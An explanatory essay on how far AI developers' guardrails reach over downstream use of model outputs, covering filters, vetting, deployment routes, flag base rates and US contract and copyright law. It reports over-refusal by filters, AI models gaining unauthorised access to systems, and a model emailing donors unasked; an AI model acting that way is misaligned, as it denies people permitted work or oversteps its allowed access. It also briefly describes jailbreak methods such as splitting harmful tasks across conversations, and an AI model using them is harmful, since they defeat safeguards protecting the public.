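# The limits of AI safety guardrails on how model outputs are used downstream

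## What guardrails are and how far each kind reaches

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks its developer did not choose or foresee. The same model may draft a letter, translate a court filing and write code. Its developer is the organisation that trains it and first makes it available. A deployer is a business or public body that builds the model into its own product or work, such as a bank that puts a chat assistant on its website. The end user is the person or program that sends the model a request and receives the output. An output is whatever the model returns, such as text, code, an image, or an action it takes through a tool like a web browser or an email account. Downstream use is anything people do with a model or its output after it leaves the developer's control. A guardrail is any measure a developer takes to prevent harmful use.

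The EU's AI Act divides the roles a little differently. Under its definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the developer is a "provider", a company that integrates a model into an AI system is a "downstream provider", and anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority is a "deployer", except in private, non-professional use. The bank with the chat assistant could be both a downstream provider and a deployer.

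Some guardrails are part of a model, and others are part of the system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Anyone who uses a model without the surrounding system does so without that system's guardrails.

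### Four kinds of guardrail

Training acts on the model itself. After the model first learns from enormous amounts of text, the developer fine-tunes it on human feedback. Raters score its answers, and further training shifts it towards the kind they scored well, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, or train a finished model to lose a particular ability, which is called unlearning. Then they attack their own model and train it on the attacks that worked. This last step can correct a failure only after someone has found an example of it, and there are many to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one crowd-sourcing effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. One known method is to split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation.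 Still, unlike every other guardrail, trained refusals come with every copy of the model and work without anyone monitoring its use.

Filtering and monitoring act on the requests sent to a model and the outputs it returns, so both require someone whose systems this traffic passes through. A filter is a separate program that checks a request or an output and stops it or sends it elsewhere. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters could block questions on hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, which happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Monitoring examines traffic over a longer period. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then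 discarding it will miss the pattern. For that reason, Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

A developer can also limit who has access to a model, which screens people before they make any request. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, a restricted sibling of Fable 5, only to partners in its cybersecurity programme, the US government and approved biology researchers. A developer can learn something from this kind of vetting about who holds the model, but not much about what they will do later.

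*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman) distinguishes a usage policy, which governs what users may do, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model may do. The two often differ. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid anyone to generate rude text. Developers make a usage policy binding by writing it into their terms of service or a licence, and they can restrict or close the account of a user who breaches it. But a contract binds only those who entered into it, a rule that lawyers call privity.

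None of these measures acts on an output after it has left the system. A watermark comes closest to doing so. It is a faint statistical pattern that a developer can add to an image or to a text's word choices. It stays in the output, but it only helps people identify the output's source, and some edits remove it.

### How the route to the user changes the developer's reach

A model can reach people in several ways, each leaving the developer with less control than the one before. The developer can offer the model through its own app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A cloud company can resell it. A customer can have a separate copy installed inside its own systems. The developer can also publish the weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download.

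| Route | What the developer can see | What it can block | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own app | Requests and outputs, for as long as it keeps them | Requests, outputs, whole accounts | Model and filters, for everyone at once | The model, at once |
| Programming interface | The deployer's traffic, often without knowing who the end user is | Requests, outputs, the deployer's account | Model and filters, but not the deployer's product | The model, at once |
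| Cloud reseller, developer runs the model | Traffic on the service it runs, including content its safety systems flag for review | Requests and outputs | Model and filters | The model, at once |
| Cloud reseller runs the model | No requests or outputs | Only what training makes the model refuse; the reseller can suspend customers | Nothing directly; it can supply a new version | The model, through the reseller |
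| Separate deployment in a customer's systems | Nothing | Only what training makes the model refuse | Nothing in place; it can offer a replacement | Future supply only |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing on other people's machines | Only trained refusals, which users can remove | Nothing in existing copies; it can publish a new version | Its own offer of the download, not the copies |

Resellers need two rows because their arrangements differ so much. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells many developers' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only AWS staff operate, so the developer never sees customers' prompts and AWS does the policing. Under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* terms, AWS may run automated checks and suspend a customer, and the customer is responsible for what its own end users put in and get out. Anthropic's *Claude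 in Microsoft Foundry* describes the opposite arrangement, in which the customer pays through Microsoft but Anthropic runs the service and reviews content that its safety systems flag. For certain other models in the same Microsoft catalogue, Microsoft's staff look for abuse.

A developer that cannot see the traffic to its model can still arrange for someone else to monitor it. Customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock must agree that AWS will store their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them. AWS's *Data retention* page describes this review as the model developer's condition of access, and requests from customers who decline fail. Anthropic has since announced a different arrangement for large companies, in which the customer stores the logs, Anthropic runs the automated detection, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. This kind of detection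 may work well against stolen passwords, but it looks weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model, since the warnings go to that same customer.

The row on separate deployments rests mainly on one well-documented case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, lists undisputed facts about Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Anthropic only supplies the model. It cannot view the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A monitoring tool records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the tool cannot intervene. To change anything, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which cloud companies and the department would test before deploying it. The court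 called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it may be unable to do so for only some users. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). According to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, the company had no reliable way to check nationality across its API customers, so it could not cut off foreign nationals alone. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later.

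Two terms from the EU's AI Act help clarify the last column of the table. The European Commission page defines withdrawal as stopping an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling systems that deployers already have. The developer of a hosted model can do both in a single step. With a separate deployment like Claude Gov, or with published weights, the developer can still withdraw the model but can't recall it. Even where recall is possible, it applies only to the model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, every text the model had already written stayed wherever its users had put it.

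### What "no legal boundary" means

Existing laws govern what people do with model outputs. Someone who uses a generated letter to cheat a pensioner commits fraud, and someone who uses generated code to enter another person's computer without permission commits a computer crime, just as if they had written the letter or the code themselves. Laws against harassment and abuse apply in the same way.

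The law ordinarily places no restriction on the output itself. Someone who receives a generated email can usually keep it, edit it and pass it on, and the law intervenes when somebody does something wrongful with it or sets about doing so. A controlled drug is different, because nobody may hold one without authority, however they got it. Some outputs are themselves restricted, most plainly sexual images of children.

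When someone calls a model "restricted", it matters which kind of boundary they mean. A technical boundary, such as a filter or a trained refusal, makes an act harder to carry out. It can work before any harm occurs, but only where someone controls the model or its traffic. A contractual boundary makes the act a breach of contract and binds only those who agreed to it. A public-law boundary, such as a criminal statute or an export control, binds people within a state's jurisdiction whether they agreed or not, but it often takes effect only after the harm and requires a culprit whom the authorities can find.

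The three kinds of guardrail can reinforce one another. The June directive was public law, and it took effect because Anthropic had a technical means of obeying it. The review condition on Bedrock is a contract term that puts a technical check in place. The limits on Claude Gov had much less support, relying only on a promise from the customer and whatever the model's training led it to refuse.

### One email, from the model to the fraud

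Suppose a cloud reseller offers a writing app that runs on a developer's model. A volunteer at an animal shelter asks the app for a short, warm email appeal to past donors. The email should say that the roof has failed and the shelter needs money by Friday, and give the account to pay into. The app writes a good appeal, and the volunteer forwards it to a few acquaintances for comment. One of them, who has never opened the app, changes the account number and sends the email to two thousand people in the shelter's name.

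Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have helped, because the volunteer's request was honest. The reseller's filter would have seen only a fundraising letter, and if the reseller runs the model, the developer could not have seen the traffic at all. Limits on access would not have helped either, because the volunteer was a legitimate customer and the fraudster needed access only to the volunteer's email. The developer has a contract with the reseller, and the reseller has one with the volunteer. None of them broke a term, and the fraudster had not agreed to any. A watermark might survive the change of account number, though perhaps not a thorough rewrite, and it could show only that a machine had drafted the text. Closing the volunteer's account would punish the wrong person. Fraud law does cover the fraudster, but it can be enforced only if someone can identify them and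 they live within a court's reach.

If the fraudster had used the app directly and asked for two thousand variants under invented charity names, monitoring could have detected the pattern and the reseller could have suspended the account. Guardrails can act on misuse that passes through the model, but they can do very little once the misuse consists of forwarding an email.

### Misuse, unfit use and misconduct by the model

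The fraud is a case of misuse, in which a person uses an output for a wrongful purpose. In public debate, people often confuse misuse with two other problems that call for different remedies.

Unfit use occurs when a deployer gives the model a job it cannot do reliably, even if nobody intends harm. The shelter would be doing this if it let the app advise donors on tax relief and the advice was wrong. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain why a developer has trouble preventing this from a distance. They come from traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where it is used. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it handles frail people who move unpredictably, while the same robot in a factory mainly needs a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. They argue that nobody can judge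 the risk of a capability apart from its application, and that a general-purpose model has more applications than anyone can list. Part of Anthropic's case against the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare was that this would be an unfit use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed Claude could not yet do the task reliably.

Misconduct by the model is a separate problem from downstream use. If the app can send mail and the volunteer asks only for a draft, the model might send it to every donor anyway. The wrong would then be in how the model produced its output, since no later user has done anything with it. The incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, also fall outside downstream use. Better training and sandboxing (restricting the tools and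 systems a model can touch) help with such misconduct, but a usage policy does not, because a model is not a party to any contract. A model's ability to break into a computer without being asked is therefore weak evidence of whether guardrails can stop a fraudster who holds a well-written email.

Official categories only partly match these distinctions. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a heading for malicious use and classes reliability problems and loss of control separately, as malfunctions. Unfit use has no heading of its own, and it is often debatable whether bad tax advice is the model's failure or the shelter's poor choice. The problems can also occur together. If the shelter gives an unreliable model full access to its email account and the model emails every donor unasked, the model has misbehaved and the shelter should not have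 given it that access.

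## Why a model often cannot tell how its output will be used

The volunteer who asked for the shelter email was honest, so a filter had nothing to find. Suppose instead that the fraudster had asked for it, in exactly the same words. The model would have received the same request and had no better reason to refuse. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general argument out of cases like this in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. It runs roughly as follows:

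1. Whether an output does harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model does not receive that context.
3. A user who means harm can leave the context out or invent a false one.
4. So the model alone cannot settle whether a request is misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell an office worker that a project deadline is hours away and that they need to open the attached file. Colleagues send each other emails like that every day. This one is an attack because of the file, which the person requesting the email need not show to the model. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor had found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. They concluded that a developer could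 stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still help, perhaps a lot. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

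None of this requires a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model or its filters to allow what the developer meant to block. Narayanan and Kapoor treat jailbreaks as a separate problem that developers might eventually fix, and their argument would apply even to a model that nobody could jailbreak.

### Does harm always depend on context?

Some outputs are harmful no matter how they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are AI-generated sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model reproduces from memory. A model doesn't need information about the user to refuse these.

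Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images of people who had not consented as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected. A request for such an image doesn't reveal whether the person in it agreed, so a developer can prevent the abuse only by blocking all intimate images. Many developers do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile. The correction is more useful than the original list because it shows that a developer doesn't need to know a user's intent if it can accept refusing everyone. How much less useful this makes the product depends on how many harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. Refusing all nude images makes it only a little less useful, while refusing all emails would make it useless.

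Detailed help with making a weapon of mass destruction is probably dangerous in nearly every context. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives vetted research institutions more detailed answers than the public gets, but it still blocks anything associated with weaponisation.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that training models to refuse is not useless. But by default they want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. The intimate images seem to favour O'Keefe, since a crude block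 inside the model works tolerably well for them. But O'Keefe's reply offers no way to make a model refuse only the phishing emails.

Much of what biologists and security specialists ask for is neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous. A dual-use output serves a harmless purpose and a harmful one equally well. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Even people who favour hard limits on models have not solved this problem yet. *Position* (2026), which argues for controlling what models can do separately from aligning them with people's preferences, lists dual-use knowledge among the open problems.

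Engineers in older industries have faced a milder version of this problem. McDermid and colleagues describe how the car industry's safety standard lets engineers analyse a component without knowing how a manufacturer will use it. In their experience, this is hard even for an electric motor, because the analyst has to cover every possible arrangement, such as a motor on the rear axle or one at each wheel.

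### What the model receives and what the user can hide

The premise that a model doesn't receive the context was stronger in 2024, when a chatbot usually worked from a few typed messages. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters on its Claude Fable models now check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files, search results and content from connected apps. If someone asks an AI agent to build the fake login page as well as write the email that leads to it, the harmful part is visible in the request. A developer can also review an account's whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging one request at a time, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests and sometimes an attack that has already happened.

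The user decides which files to attach and which parts of the job to do elsewhere. The user can also lie. Anyone can type "this is my own server," and the model usually has no way to check. Anthropic reports that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Careless people may well state their purpose openly, and trained refusals can stop them, so the model is most likely to lack context about the users who worry developers most. Harmless outputs can also add up to a harmful whole, even when a reviewer would rightly find nothing wrong with any single step. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in privacy.

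### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Many malicious requests differ slightly from harmless ones, and a filter can detect the difference. But most of the people it flags will still be honest, because honest users far outnumber malicious ones.

In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 1,000,000 similar requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

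| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, which is about 0.9%. For every malicious request that the filter catches, it flags about 105 harmless ones. In general, if *p* is the malicious share of requests, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

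share of flags that are right = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When the share of requests that are harmful (*p*) is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on how the rate of wrongful flags (*f*) compares with *p*. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add five correct flags and barely change the share that are correct. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would make about 9% of flags correct. For half of flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

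A filter can be worth using even if few of its flags are correct, depending on what a flag leads to and how bad a miss would be. A developer that closed the account behind every flag in the table would lose thousands of honest customers to stop fewer than a hundred malicious requests. But if a flag only sends the request to a somewhat weaker model, and a miss might help someone build a biological weapon, 105 wrongful flags for each correct one could be acceptable.

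### Identical requests

The filter in the table works because the malicious requests differ in some way from the harmless ones. If all 1,000,000 requests had identical wording, a filter that works only from the text could not tell them apart. It could flag none of them, or it could flag them all and stop 999,900 honest users along with the 100 malicious ones. If it flagged at random, it could catch 95% of the malicious requests only by also flagging about 95% of the harmless ones, or 949,905 requests. Whether it flags every request or a random selection, about one flagged request in 10,000 is malicious, the same share as among all requests, so the flag adds no information.

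Neither better training nor a more capable model changes this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two users. Adding a second filter that works from the same text doesn't help either. McDermid and colleagues ask whether developers could assess the strength of guardrails using the concept of a common mode failure, in which several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Two filters faced with identical requests from both users are a clear example. Additional filters can catch a request that one filter happens to miss, but they can't supply information that is missing from the text.

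In practice, a developer therefore has to choose whether to answer or refuse a whole class of dual-use requests. Anthropic built a third option into Claude Fable 5, which is to switch to an older model. At launch, this covered most requests on biology and chemistry. It does not require judging intent, because honest and malicious biologists both get an answer from a model with less dangerous knowledge. This works only as long as the older model is capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to be dangerous.

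### What developers and testers have measured

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company believes are probably harmless but blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Within weeks, after researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

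Anthropic's launch figure, flags in under 5% of sessions, was an average over all kinds of use. People who worked in the affected fields had a very different experience. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers:

- Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found that the older model answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%.
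- Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. When it counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from about 93% to 56%.

These questions came from tests, not attackers, so nearly all the refusals were presumably mistaken. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that asking what mitochondria are triggered the biology filter, and one researcher reported a flag in a session whose only input was "Hello". Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO that the system had rerouted routine defensive work such as incident response. This suggests that the filter mostly detects the topic of cybersecurity and does little to distinguish attackers from defenders.

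Anthropic has since narrowed both filters. In August 2026 it reported that an update had led to about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a less capable model. If the new filter misses nothing harmful that the old one caught, at least 85% of the old biology flags in that test were on requests that Anthropic now considers harmless. The company checked that the new filter still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure for how much it misses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* makes a narrower claim, that flags on harmless elementary biology and medical questions fell by 85%.

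The same announcement reports 60% fewer wrongful flags in cybersecurity. Part of that drop comes from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. A developer can therefore reduce wrongful flags by permitting more, without getting better at telling honest users from malicious ones. Anthropic also defines a false positive as a filter responding to content outside the area it is meant to cover. Virology is within a covered area, so blocking an honest virologist would not ordinarily count as an error, even though the missing-context argument is about such users.

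Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of wrongful flags. Some customers also pay for requests that are wrongly flagged, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has produced anything. Anthropic says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It also says biology is among the areas where its false positive rates are lowest, but does not give the rates.

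The evidence on how well the filters resist deliberate attack is better. Anthropic reported at the June launch that an outside partner had sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none. Participants in a paid bug hunt found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. These results are impressive for openly harmful requests, but they show little about how the filters would treat the virologist, because a filter that blocked every question about viruses would do equally well on these tests.

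### Checking the person instead of the request

The main reply to the missing-context argument is that developers can obtain some of the context, above all by verifying who the user is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vetting process approves 90% of the honest people behind the million identical requests and 5% of the malicious ones. If the developer answers only approved users, 899,910 honest people and 5 malicious ones get an answer, and the developer turns away 99,990 honest people and 95 malicious ones. That is still a lot of wrongful refusals, but a text filter could not have separated the two groups at all, because their requests are identical.

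Developers have begun to check who some of their users are. A 2025 Anthropic document describes exempting some users from its filters after staff manually checked their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with Anthropic's policies and their information security. OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that use its programming interface, though an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that it verified the organisation, not each user.

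The programmes grew quickly in 2026 as the models became better at hacking. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a scheme for people who defend computer systems. By April, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the company was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and offering them a model trained to refuse less security work. The scheme replaces a judgement about the text with one about the person. In a later example from OpenAI, the standard system flags a request about a publicly known software flaw as a possible risk and invites the user to apply for trusted access.

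Anthropic went further that April and restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and two months later it judged the filters on Fable 5 good enough. It now combines filters with vetting by offering the same model as Fable 5.1, with stricter filters for the public, and as Mythos 5.1, with looser filters for approved users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, sets out three levels of access for security professionals and acknowledges that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work.

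The same has happened in biology. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life science research, to vetted organisations in the United States, and in September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved staff to qualify. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier that gives vetted organisations access to the company's ordinary models for biological work. Anthropic developed its own life sciences programme with the US government.

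Most of what a developer can verify is a user's identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, bank-style customer checks, and signals from the user's device. In autumn 2026, OpenAI also began requiring individual members to log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful to an attacker. Beyond these identity checks, OpenAI requires approved users to have authority over the systems they test, and its filters can still block a request that looks offensive or too ambiguous.

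The checks can also fail. OpenAI had to remove some individual members and ask them to reapply after it found a technical fault in its verification process. Its cybersecurity programme also excludes anyone under 18 and isn't available in every region, and in September 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. An independent researcher in an excluded country may be as honest as a bank's security team and still get the weaker model.

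Vetting suits fields where honest users are fairly few and have an employer or work record that someone can check. It helps much less with phishing emails, Narayanan and Kapoor's original example, because almost everyone writes emails and verifying a user's identity doesn't show where a link leads. They recommend email scanners and lists of known harmful web addresses. These check the link or attachment itself, which the model that wrote the email may never have received.

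## Whether any legal restriction travels with an output

To control an output after it left the model, a developer would need either a contract with each person who later received it or a right that binds whoever holds it, and in the United States developers mostly have neither. Copyright is an example of such a right. Someone who buys a novel second-hand may not print and sell copies of it, even though they have never dealt with its author.

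### Who owns an output

Under US law, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office explained in March 2023 how it applies this rule to generative AI. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the Office will not register the result, because the machine determines the rhymes and the words, and the user resembles a patron who instructs an artist. A journalist can register an article that includes AI-written passages, but must disclaim those passages. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the human-author rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

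The developer's claim to own an output is even weaker than the user's. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) conclude that if anyone owns part of an output, it is probably the user, whose prompt may be creative enough to deserve protection. They also show that developers rarely claim to own outputs. OpenAI assigns to the user whatever rights it may have, and Google promises not to claim ownership of what Gemini generates.

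Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2024 transferred its rights in outputs only to users who complied with the rest of the terms. Anthropic probably has no such rights to withhold from users who break the terms, so this condition is unlikely to tie a usage policy to the output itself.

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied 86 generative AI tools and found that most providers take a licence to reuse whatever users submit, with similar terms for outputs. Such a licence lets the provider use the material but not stop anyone else from using it.

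Some other countries are more willing to recognise copyright in outputs. The UK's copyright act of 1988 treated the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. The user owned the copyright, so even in that case the developer gained no control over the image.

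Ownership would be a poor safety measure in any case, because copyright covers how a procedure is expressed but not the procedure itself. Anyone could reword a set of instructions for breaking into a network and pass them on. Copyright does restrict an output that reproduces an existing work. If a model recites a song lyric, the songwriter's copyright applies to the copy wherever it goes, but the right to object belongs to the songwriter.

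### Contracts and people who never agreed to them

A contract can restrict uses that copyright allows, but it binds only the parties to it. Suppose A opens an account with a developer and accepts terms that forbid fraud. A asks the model for a sample scam letter that pretends to be from a bank's "security department", uses it in a staff training course and posts it online. B, who never accepted the terms and so is not bound by them, finds the letter and uses it to trick C into revealing a password.

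The developer has a contract with A, who kept to it, and no contract with B. C can sue B for fraud but ordinarily can't enforce the developer's terms, because C is not a party to them either. If A had broken a term by posting the letter, the developer could sue A for whatever loss it could prove, but B could go on using the letter. The developer's position improves only if A and B were working together. Henderson and Lemley think it might then have a claim against A.

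A developer can require its customers to impose the same terms on their own customers. This can work along a chain of businesses that sign contracts with each other, but it stops working once someone passes an output on without conditions. Developers generally don't forbid such sharing. American courts have sometimes allowed restrictions to bind later owners of a particular object or piece of software, but in those cases the terms were attached to the item itself. OpenAI attaches no terms to the text that ChatGPT returns.

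Even the direct user may not have a contract with the developer. US courts usually enforce terms that the user clicked to accept, but usually not terms that were merely posted on the website. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court held that Bright Data had not breached Facebook's and Instagram's terms by collecting public posts, because it could see them without logging in. At the time of Henderson and Lemley's research, people could also use a version of ChatGPT without an account.

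### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

Even if A accepted the terms and broke them, A can still argue in defence that federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", the developer's claim. Contract law in the United States is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. To decide whether a state claim is preempted, most courts ask whether it has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

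Courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is an extra element that saves a claim from preemption by copyright law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that it is, since a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. Courts that follow this decision almost never find a contract claim preempted. The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, in a case where Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was using a contract to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Henderson and Lemley consider Genius's position almost exactly that of a developer that sues someone for training a model on its outputs.

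In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California, William Alsup, went further. X, the social media company, had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. Alsup held that X's claims were preempted because they conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, even apart from section 301. He gave three reasons:

- X's users had given it only a non-exclusive licence to their posts, so it had no right to exclude others.
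- Its terms would have abolished fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.
- They would also have locked up material that Congress left free for everyone, such as user names and likes.

Each of these reasons would apply to a developer that disclaims ownership of its outputs and then forbids people to learn from them. But Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and he said that laws such as state privacy laws should survive because they serve a different purpose.

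The case for preemption holds only if AI outputs are outside copyright's protection but still within the area where copyright law displaces state claims. Courts have often accepted this combination for facts and unoriginal databases, but Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that no court had decided the point for machine-written text, and that one appeals court held in 2004 that a claim over bare ideas was not preempted.

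### Why terms against misuse may fare better than terms against competition

Henderson and Lemley expect the outcome to depend on what a term forbids. In their example of a responsible-use term, a group uses ChatGPT to write replies for a disinformation campaign. If OpenAI sued, the group could argue that it only copied text OpenAI doesn't own. OpenAI could reply that it objects to the deception, which a court might well accept as the extra element. A term is more likely to hold up the more specific it is and the less it has to do with copying.

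A ban on using outputs to build a competing model is much closer to a ban on copying. It also faces objections from competition law and public policy. California, where many developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to compete. Developers that defend training on other people's writing as fair use would also be asking a court to deny their rivals the same freedom.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use. Developers may have held back partly because a loss could set a precedent against their own terms, while a win could strengthen the websites whose terms forbid AI companies to collect their content. Courts seem to have added little since. McCabe (2026) wrote in *Shadow Derivatives* that courts had still not examined the provisions AI companies use to keep control of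 what their systems learn.

McCabe, who negotiated technology contracts for twenty years, worries that such terms are too effective. He argues that AI companies use contracts to gain exclusive control over things that copyright law deliberately leaves unowned. His view can be reconciled with Henderson and Lemley's "mirage" because a large company that wants to keep its supplier will often obey a doubtful term to avoid a lawsuit. A fraudster has no such reason to obey, so the terms may constrain honest businesses far more than the people whose misuse matters most.

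Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are wrongful. A statute would bind people who receive an output as well as the user who agreed to the terms of service, and it would come from a public process instead of a company's legal department. They accept the drawback that the US Constitution prevents legislatures from banning much hate speech and disinformation, whereas a private company can forbid both in its terms. But contracts depend on companies to sue, and companies have more to gain from suing competitors than from suing propagandists.

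### Anti-hacking law

Developers might also argue that someone who breaks their terms is using their computers without permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who "exceed authorized access" to a computer, and some courts used to apply it to people who had only broken a website's rules. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to access the database, even though he did so for an improper purpose.

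By the same reasoning, a customer who may use a model does not become a hacker by using it for something the developer forbids. Henderson and Lemley think that talking a model out of a refusal wouldn't count as hacking either, since the user only rephrases a question. Someone who gets in with a stolen password faces much greater legal risk. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer keys to make harmful images with an OpenAI model, and its claims included one under the Act. The law here protects access to the model, and it would apply whatever the group did with the images.

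### Distillation

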